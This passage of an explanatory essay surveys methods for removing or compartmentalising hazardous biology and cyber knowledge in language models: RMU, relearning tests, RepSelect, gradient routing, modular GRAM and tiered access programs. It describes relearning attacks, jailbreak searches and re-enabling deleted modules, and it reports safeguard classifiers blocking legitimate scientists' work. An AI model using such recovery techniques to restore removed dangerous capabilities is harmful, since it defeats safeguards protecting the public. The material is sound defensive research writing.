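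The forget loss is small only if every token of hazardous text produces nearly the same large random vector, whatever the token means. The later layers then receive noise that they cannot use. The retain loss penalises any change in how the model represents harmless text, and *α* weights this penalty. Without this penalty, training could lower the forget loss by corrupting the model's representations of all text.

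On Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, RMU cut the biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and the cybersecurity score from 49.7% to 29.0%, close to chance. The score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on a smaller model did far worse. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still left a score of 43.8%, and it nearly destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation.

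Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, resembles RMU in that it changes the model's activations on dangerous material while holding the others in place. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, whereas circuit breaking makes them perpendicular to their original values, so that they no longer point towards the original content. Circuit breaking is mainly meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. In tests that supplied the opening words of such an answer, as if the model had already agreed to help, the activations moved away from their original direction and often became much larger, which makes the interruption easy to detect from inside the model.

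### Gone or only hidden?

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU removes knowledge. They trained simple programs to read the answers to WMDP questions directly from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. However, they tried this on only one question from each subject. RMU also alters only three layers, and they conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They recommended it mainly for closed models, whose users cannot freely retrain them.

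A later analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, supports that suspicion. It attributes much of RMU's effect to the noise itself. Removing the noise made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and restored a significant part, but not all, of its knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. Simply retraining an unlearned model on the missing facts would not settle the matter, since any model can learn facts that someone teaches it. They therefore chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The test has four steps:

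1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Divide them at random into a large group *T* and a small group *V*.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on *T* only.
4. Ask it about *V*.

Knowing when the *Titanic* sank does not help anyone work out when the World Health Organization was founded. So if the fine-tuned model can answer the questions in *V*, the answers must have been in its weights before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning undid a general tendency not to produce them.

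The researchers applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent on the unwanted facts combined with ordinary training on the rest, and training on wrong answers. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for the final questions. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model on *V* after the same fine-tuning).

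For facts the model had learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is four-fifths of the original lead over chance. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's score fell to 25% on the material it was supposed to keep, fine-tuning still brought back many of the dates.

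They checked the test on a model whose weights were certain to still contain the facts. They taught it invented birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the birthdays by adjusting only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% after the suppression and returned to 83% after fine-tuning on other birthdays.

In another experiment with invented birthdays, two of the three methods did seem to remove them, with recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% after the same fine-tuning, so little was left to recover. But the model being tested had learned the birthdays in a brief fine-tuning run just before unlearning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such learning is superficial and easy to reverse. Knowledge of virology comes from pretraining, so tests that insert facts and then remove them probably make unlearning look more effective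 than it is.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearning would work if a model's behaviour closely matched that of a model that had never learned the material. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. Next, they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on text in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

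They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The bilingual model had received the same imitation training, so the difference in how quickly the two picked up Korean came from their starting weights.

This suggested a way to make ordinary unlearning last. Developers already use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. If they first make the large model unlearn a subject, the new model learns from outputs that do not show knowledge of the subject, and it does not inherit the old weights, where that knowledge could remain. In experiments with Korean and with multiplication and division, models distilled this way resisted relearning far better than models that had only been through unlearning,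 and in some cases almost as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

Distilling into a wholly new model costs nearly as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They mix its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × noise.

*α* sets how much of the original model is lost, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. *β* sets the strength of the noise and matters less. Distillation from the undamaged model then restores the wanted abilities. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to classify every document.

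Those results come from artificial tasks, in which the unwanted ability is fairly easy to distinguish from the rest. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the procedure again slowed relearning, but MMLU scores were on average 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. A large developer could use much more. These experiments don't show whether more distillation would restore the vaccine assistant's immunology without also restoring its knowledge of weapons.

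### The 2026 methods

In 2026, two teams tried to make unlearning durable without rebuilding the model. Both started by observing that a model's activations on hazardous text vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation, called dominant components, mostly carry material common to many kinds of text. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) translated some of these components into words and found "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". The directions with little variation, called minor components, respond to narrow technical content.

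Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, which are also the ones that relearning restores first. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

share of the change that relearning reverses ≈ 1 − exp(−*k* · *σ*² · *T*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the activations along a direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *k* is a constant. Relearning would thus need 100 times as many steps to reverse a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

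RepSelect calculates the change in weights that would make the model worse at the forget set, shrinks the parts of that change along the dominant directions, and applies what remains. Sondej and colleagues compared it with five other methods, including RMU, on three models and five sets of material. They let each method worsen the model's prediction of ordinary text by the same small amount, then fine-tuned each model on related hazardous or abusive examples. In all 15 combinations of model and material, the reduction in the probability of the unwanted answer that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competing method.

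The factor is so large partly because the competing methods had barely any effect under such a tight limit on damage. RepSelect's own results vary. On biology with Llama 3.1, the probability of the unwanted answer was 1.7% after unlearning and rose only to 3.3% after the attack. For abusive replies about animals, the reduction could be as little as 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, making a particular 50-token reply about a thousand times less likely. But the model may still produce an abusive reply that is worded differently.

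CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes them from the calculation of the loss instead. They tested MCU on Llama 3.1 with Deeb and Roger's procedure, and the table gives their results for biology. "MLP breaking" is an unlearning loss that, like circuit breaking, makes activations perpendicular to the original ones.

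| Method | MMLU (%) | Biology after unlearning (%) | Biology after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With CIR and MCU together, the model still scored near chance after relearning and lost almost no general knowledge. CIR accounted for most of the improvement. MCU improved the results by a few points in biology and somewhat more in cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%, but it made little difference when Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU alone. They did not test it against jailbreaks.

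### Harmless questions with the wrong words

RMU lowered its model's MMLU score by almost 20 points in these biology tests, compared with one or two in the original paper. The models and settings differed, but the forget loss also contributed to the drop. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that RMU pushes the representation of every forget-set token towards the random vector. A paper on enhancing a pathogen contains a few dangerous phrases and many ordinary words such as "cell", "infection" and "dose", and RMU pushes the representations of them all towards that vector.

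A harmless question that contains such words can therefore trigger some of the same noise. Someone who asks the vaccine assistant how long a measles vaccine keeps in a refrigerator may get a muddled answer, because "measles" and "vaccine" also occur in the forget set. In one respect this is worse than a refusal, because the user may not realize that a safeguard has intervened.

Li and colleagues saw the effect across whole subjects. Their unlearned model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but did much worse in introductory virology and computer security. RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with a set they had collected that included harmless virology, which the retain loss could have protected. Training on neighbouring material tended to teach the model what it was supposed to lose.

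Later work has addressed this overlap directly. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark for unlearning when the forget and retain material overlap, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes disturbing only selected features of the activations. Sondej and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, the 50 most dominant directions for hazardous biology also accounted for 36% of the variation in the model's activations on harmless text. By avoiding those directions, RepSelect kept MMLU scores within one or two percentage points of the original. However, a model's score on a broad exam can stay nearly the same even when its performance on a small subject falls sharply, as happened with virology under RMU.

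### Unlearning compared with filtering

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering followed by retraining. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes, and a developer can repeat it whenever testers find a new hazard. Unlearning may also work on tendencies such as flattery or abusiveness, which filtering handles badly.

So far, filtering has withstood retraining better than unlearning has. Rathi and Radford found that it took up to 13 times as much text to restore a capability in filtered models as in an unlearned one. They argue that pretraining does not organise a model so that a capability can be cut out afterwards. The 2026 methods weaken that argument, but their main tests compared them with other unlearning methods, not with filtered models. The tests also used small attacks. In biology, Sondej and colleagues' simulated attacker had 282 short texts, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance*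 used 300 million tokens. Resistance to a small attack may be enough for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one.

A developer who wants to release an unlearned model therefore needs some way to show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger offer a strict definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let *U*(*θ*) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

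*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers rely on attacks, and a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the rest, and the model would pass Deeb and Roger's test with its knowledge intact. Lee and colleagues' test is harder to pass because the unlearned model must relearn the subject as slowly as a model that was never trained on it, under several kinds of retraining. But the developer then needs a filtered model for comparison, at least on a small scale, and unlearning was meant to avoid that expense.

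Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. They distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They consider true forgetting the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, and find that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

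Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger's procedure needs test items that give no information about one another, and they see no good way to divide an ability such as programming into independent pieces. Planning an experiment and working out why a virus will not grow are also hard to divide, and these may be the skills an attacker most needs from the vaccine assistant.

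## Removable modules and access by clearance

Filtering and unlearning both produce a single model that lacks the removed subject, whoever is using it. That may suit an open-weight developer, but the model can't help a virologist who has a good reason to ask. The developer of the vaccine assistant could train a second model with virology left in for vetted laboratories, and a third with cybersecurity left in for security firms, but each would cost about as much to train as the first.

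A removable module is the closest technical counterpart of a compartment. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about a subject, such as virology, into a small set of weights reserved for that subject. If the developer sets those weights to zero, the model should behave almost as if it had never been trained on virology. The developer can leave them in place so that the model can help a vetted laboratory.

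### Steering what a model learns

Ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole model because any text can change any weight. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction, and then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a condition to this step. In simplified form,

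change in a weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient,

where the mask is usually 0 or 1 and depends on both the weight and the text. If the mask is 0, the text cannot change that weight, although the weight still helps to make the prediction.

To remove a subject from a language model, they used a three-step procedure:

1. Add new neurons, the small computing units that make up a layer, to some of the layers.
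2. Train the model from scratch. On hazardous text, slow or stop learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new ones do most of it.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Routing's main advantage over deleting hazardous text is that it can also work on text that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues found that a model tends to store what it learns from unlabelled text in the same place as what it learns from labelled text on the same subject. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from the word "California" to one of the many numbers that its layers pass to each other. After training, that number was also associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had not routed those words.

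Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Suppose the new neurons have already learned from the labelled papers what a filovirus is, and the model then reads an unlabelled web page about Ebola. The new neurons help to predict the words on the page, which makes the prediction error smaller, so the rest of the model has less to learn from the page. Absorption therefore requires the new neurons to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. The researchers did not see it in DEMix, an older design in which only one module in each layer works at a time, because the general module has to learn the unlabelled page by itself.

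Separating the knowledge reduced general ability in these early models. When the researchers labelled only some of the children's stories about trees and forests, routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but the model also got worse at other stories. In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, they routed just 20 terms, including "virus", "antibodies" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web pages slightly more than its predictions of virology papers. A short period of training on web pages undid most of the general damage. After retraining on two virology papers, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher on virology than before the deletion, and 0.03 higher on web pages.

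### Taking biology out of a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The original method blocked gradients on their way back through the model, which also disturbed learning in other places. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and discard the unwanted ones just before the update. They divide the training text into three groups:

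| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the harmless group without the reserved weights teaches the model to manage without them, so deleting them later does less damage.

The team tested this by trying to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate each word to earlier ones, for biology. They used Wikipedia's own classifier to label the articles and gave each one a single topic, so an article about a drug might count as medicine even if it contained a lot of biology. They labelled a tenth of the non-biology text as harmless and left the rest unlabelled.

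For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. At the same level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than both. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model with the wider filter. This is the paper's most useful result for the vaccine assistant, because a cautious filter would remove medicine and chemistry. The masked model needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

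Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to reach that level, while the masked model needed 92 million, seven times as many. The model with the wider filter also needed 92 million, and the one with the narrower filter needed 85 million, so masking was about as durable as filtering. Still, the attack was large for a model of this size. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion original training tokens, or about 137 million, and the attacker had to supply two-thirds of that amount to retrain the masked model.

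Masking has a clearer advantage over filtering when the labels are wrong. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model, which had been trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the information had therefore leaked into the general weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

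### Sixteen models from one training run

Selective Gradient Masking yields two versions of a model, one with knowledge of the sensitive subject and one without. A developer also has reason to separate sensitive subjects from each other, such as virology from cybersecurity, just as a government divides its secrets into compartments. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, did this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

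GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. A layer's output is then

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*x*) + *m*₃ · nuclear physics(*x*) + *m*₄ · Lisp(*x*),

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Lisp, a programming language that is rare in the training data, stands in for specialised or private code. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations of the same model.

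When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module predict together. The module learns from every virology batch, and the developer chooses how often the core does too. In the main experiment, which used a model with 800 million parameters, the core learned from about half of these batches. Training the core on virology improves the model's performance on virology when the module is on, but it also puts some virology into weights that every user shares, which a strict "no write down" rule would forbid.

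The training program switches on a random module a fifth of the time when training on general text, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

To compare models, Roland and colleagues look at how far an ordinary model, trained on everything, had got in its training when it predicted a kind of text equally well:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to match this loss) / (training the ordinary model needed to reach its own final loss).

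A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as the ordinary model, and lower values are better for subjects the developer wants to remove. For example, on children's stories sorted by topic, a model with the "alien encounters" module on scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. The corresponding filtered model scored 0.99 and 0.65.

The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues tested it with all four modules off and with each one on alone, and compared these five configurations with five separately filtered models. The results were nearly the same, and training the single model took a fifth of the computation needed for the five filtered ones. When they switched on all four modules together, which they had never done during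 training, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone.

They also fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning mostly undid the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. But the simulated attacker had only half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models.

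GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team trained the two largest sizes only once. As size increased, models with subjects removed fell further behind the ordinary model on those subjects. But Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. An attacker cares about absolute ability, so a large model with its virology module off could be more useful to them than a small model with nothing removed.

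A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. The developer trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a separate small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on each sensitive subject. The argument for GRAM therefore depends on two other results. LoRA adapters interfered with each other when the researchers switched on several at once. When the researchers removed half of the labels, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This second advantage comes from absorption, since GRAM keeps all the modules active on unlabelled text.

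At a ratio of 0.60, the model still predicted the removed subjects as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Much of this ability is probably general skill with English and scientific writing, which no method should remove, but the measure cannot separate that skill from knowledge of viruses. Nobody has yet tested whether these models could answer a virologist's questions. The researchers also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents. Absorption may handle these documents worst, because they have the least in common with the labelled text. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

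It is also an open question whether fine-tuning such a model into an assistant would spread knowledge from the modules into the core or strengthen the separation. The researchers also acknowledge that some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with useful knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure that it ever will.

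### When someone else holds the weights

Anyone who has the complete weights can switch the modules back on. Roland and colleagues found that as they gradually turned a module up from 0 to 1, performance on its subject returned to the ordinary model's level, while general performance stayed the same. This is convenient for developers, but it also means that someone who stole the weights could restore the knowledge without hazardous documents or further training.

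An open-weight developer must therefore delete the modules before publishing the model. The published model is then roughly equivalent to a filtered model and has the same weaknesses. Users can retrain it, give it dangerous documents to read or get it to work out some of the missing facts.

Modules protect less well against theft than filtering does. A developer who serves vetted laboratories has to keep the virology module on a working server, where it could be stolen, whereas a developer who trained only on filtered text has no such module. Storing the module apart from the core, on fewer and better guarded machines, would help because a thief would have to break into both sets of machines. Modules therefore make most sense for closed models, whose developer decides which users get which configuration.

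### Deciding who gets access

The developer then needs a reliable way to decide who is a virologist. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might well need to know this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies no longer recognise it. The wording of the question doesn't show which of them is asking, and any explanation the user adds could be a lie. Attackers can also break a request that a model would refuse into a series of innocent-looking questions like this one.

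Wybitul therefore proposes relying on evidence that is hard to fake. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each requiring a particular kind of proof. In his example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Commercial identity checks cost less than two dollars per user. They don't show what a user intends, so they mainly discourage misuse and leave a record for investigators.

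The system also has to detect when a conversation enters a restricted category. Developers usually use a classifier that reads the model's answers, but they often make it much smaller than the model to avoid delays, and attackers can exploit the difference in ability. Wybitul suggests that modules could also be used for detection. The model would switch on its virology module only when it needed virology, and a separate program would detect this and check the user's authorisation. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody has built such a system, and it would need modules that switch themselves on, whereas in GRAM the operator chooses which modules are on.

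*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares two ways of organising access. In one, approved users reach a version with the sensitive capability through a separate, secured service, and everyone else gets a version without it. In the other, everyone uses the full version, and the system checks for permission only when someone tries to use the sensitive capability. The second way gives more people the full version, but its security depends on recognising every such attempt. With separate versions, a missed attempt does less harm because ordinary users' version lacks the capability.

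### One model under two names

Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are an example of tiered access without knowledge restriction. Fable is available to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which limit what it will do for a user without removing any of its knowledge.

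When the safeguards flag a question to Fable, the system usually passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user may therefore get an answer from a model with less knowledge. If the safeguards miss the question, Fable answers it with the same knowledge as Mythos.

In its *System Card* (2026), which covers the previous versions, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is the same model behind stricter safeguards. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but to keep a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, it accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. If Fable ran without a virology module, a successful jailbreak would expose much less,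 and the classifiers could perhaps be less strict.

### Applying for clearance

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes an admissions process much like a government's. As of October 2026 it had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
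| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, an organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks and that it controls the devices its staff use. It also needs evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or an official credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier.

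Approval, like a clearance, does not give access by itself. On business accounts, an administrator also has to assign access to particular roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises giving the highest tier only to the small group whose work is still blocked at the tier below. This resembles the need-to-know rule, although the organisation largely applies it to itself. Approval normally covers work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do and can withdraw their access at any time.

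Legitimate users who lack the required credentials get less access. An independent researcher, however skilled, can enter the Defense tier but not the other two. A small testing firm with no official credits or accreditation can apply for the Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Rejected applicants can keep using the general models and reapply after seven days. The safeguards may sometimes block permitted work even for approved users.

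Biologists have waited longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explained that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the weaker Opus models. An access programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, had just enrolled its first participants. By November, the company described the programme as recently expanded. For several months, most vaccine researchers could not use the best available model in their own field, whatever their qualifications.

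Wybitul estimates that the inconvenience would be small, because even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to an AI assistant. That is an average across all users, however, and such a system might affect nearly every question a virologist asks. He also warns that linking people's identities to their questions risks surveillance and leaks, and that some countries may not issue the certificates a developer asks for. He proposes that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, review applicants from those countries by hand. Qualified researchers there would then depend on an AI company's staff to judge unfamiliar credentials.

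## Training on a narrow field or leaving out a subject

In narrow training, the developer chooses what a model needs to know and leaves out the rest, whereas filtering, unlearning and removable modules all start from a list of dangers. A vaccine assistant might learn immunology, clinical trial design and ordinary English, but it would know nothing about breaking into computers because its work doesn't require it.

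### The case for separate specialists

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made an influential case for specialised AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large collection of services could provide the same abilities as a single, very broad system, with each service doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Many writers on advanced AI had assumed it would be a single system with long-term goals of its own. In Drexler's account, some services would help develop new ones, and none would need to pursue goals in the world at large.

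Drexler's services perform narrow tasks, but some of them have broad knowledge. Translation, for example, is a bounded task that benefits from broad knowledge of the world, and Drexler saw no danger in a translator having it. His proposal therefore supports limits on a system's tasks more directly than limits on its knowledge.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest in *On the creation of narrow AI* that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand and verify. Acting independently in the world also takes a wide range of skills, so a system with only a few should be less able to escape human control.

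At a parliamentary hearing with the UK's AI Security Institute on 13 October 2026, the Labour MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers had to train models on everything in the world, and suggested that models for very specific public-sector tasks would be much easier to contain. The official listing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows that the Institute's director, Henry De Zoete, gave evidence that day. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared in the panel before his.

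The committee, which includes Edwards, published its first report from the inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in November. The report distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by the fact that it serves many purposes rather than one specific task. It lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, such as the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, but does not include the breadth of a model's knowledge.

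### Why developers build general models

A developer can sell one general model to a vaccine laboratory, a law firm and a software company, and spread the cost of training over all of them. The developer of a specialist model has to recover that cost from one market, while competing with general models that are often better at the same speciality. As Michaud and colleagues observe, the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. When companies want a specialist model, they usually fine-tune a general one, which leaves most of its other knowledge in place.

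In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4, a general model, carefully designed instructions and worked examples. It scored 90.2% on questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had tuned for medicine. Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general model with extra medical training, so the comparison provides no evidence in favour of training a model only on medical text.

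More recent results with small models are mixed. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on medical instructions. Average scores on four multiple-choice medical tests rose by about two points in the three smaller models, but fell from 50.6% to 48.0% in the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. All four models became better at summarising patients' questions.

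The same fine-tuning made the models less safe. In one test set, a model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 18% of the jailbreak prompts before the medical training and 60% after it. A hospital that commissions the usual kind of "medical model" may therefore get a general model with weaker refusals.

The economic argument is weaker outside language. Michaud and colleagues point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large collection of text, and neither do models that predict protein shapes. Narrow training is already normal where the data for a task is plentiful and looks nothing like ordinary writing. It is harder for assistants that have to understand a request, reason about it and explain the answer, because those abilities seem to come from broad training.

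### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Michaud and colleagues tested whether broad training is ever necessary for learning a narrow skill, or merely convenient. They used small neural networks and an artificial puzzle so that they could control exactly which skills the training data contained.

The puzzle uses a row of 64 random bits, each either 0 or 1. A simple task picks out four of the bits and asks whether the number of ones among them is odd or even, a property called parity. There are four simple tasks, which use different bits, and one composite task, which asks for the parity of all 16 bits together. Extra bits at the start of the row tell the network which task to do. The tasks are related because

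parity of all 16 bits = parity of (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄),

where each *p* is the answer to one simple task, written as 1 for odd and 0 for even.

If a developer wants a network that can do only the composite task, training it on that task alone can fail. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks this way, and none had learned the task after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of all five tasks, and 27 of those learned the composite task, usually within 200 million examples.

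Parity is hard to learn directly because partial progress does not improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing. The simple tasks break the problem into parts that a network can learn one at a time, and then it only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and somewhat more reliably than those with one, which fits the explanation that an early layer solves the simple tasks and a later one combines the results.

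If real skills depend on each other in this way, a developer cannot always tell which subjects a specialist model can do without. Planning an animal study, for example, may depend on reasoning habits that a model learns from statistics, computer code or even legal argument. But the researchers designed the puzzle to have this structure, call it fairly contrived, and do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks.

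Sasaki and colleagues trained a medical language model from random weights. It scored nearly 0% because it never learned to produce ordinary language. This is weak evidence against narrow pretraining, since the model was trained on only about 52,000 medical instructions. A serious attempt would use a large library of medical text and enough general prose to teach the language.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

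If breadth is necessary for learning but not for use, a developer could train a general model first and then extract the wanted skill. One way is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron a score for its importance to the skill they wanted to keep:

score = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|,

and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first.

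Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then tried to remove one family and keep the other. Pruning quickly damaged the skill they wanted to keep. Briefly retraining the networks on that skill repaired it, but often partly restored the unwanted skill too, although the networks had not practised it. The two skills shared neurons to a degree that depended on the random starting weights, so pruning separated them cleanly in only some networks.

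The researchers got better results by reorganising the network before cutting it. They trained it further on the wanted skill while adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = *λ* × (sum over all neurons of the size of that neuron's weights).

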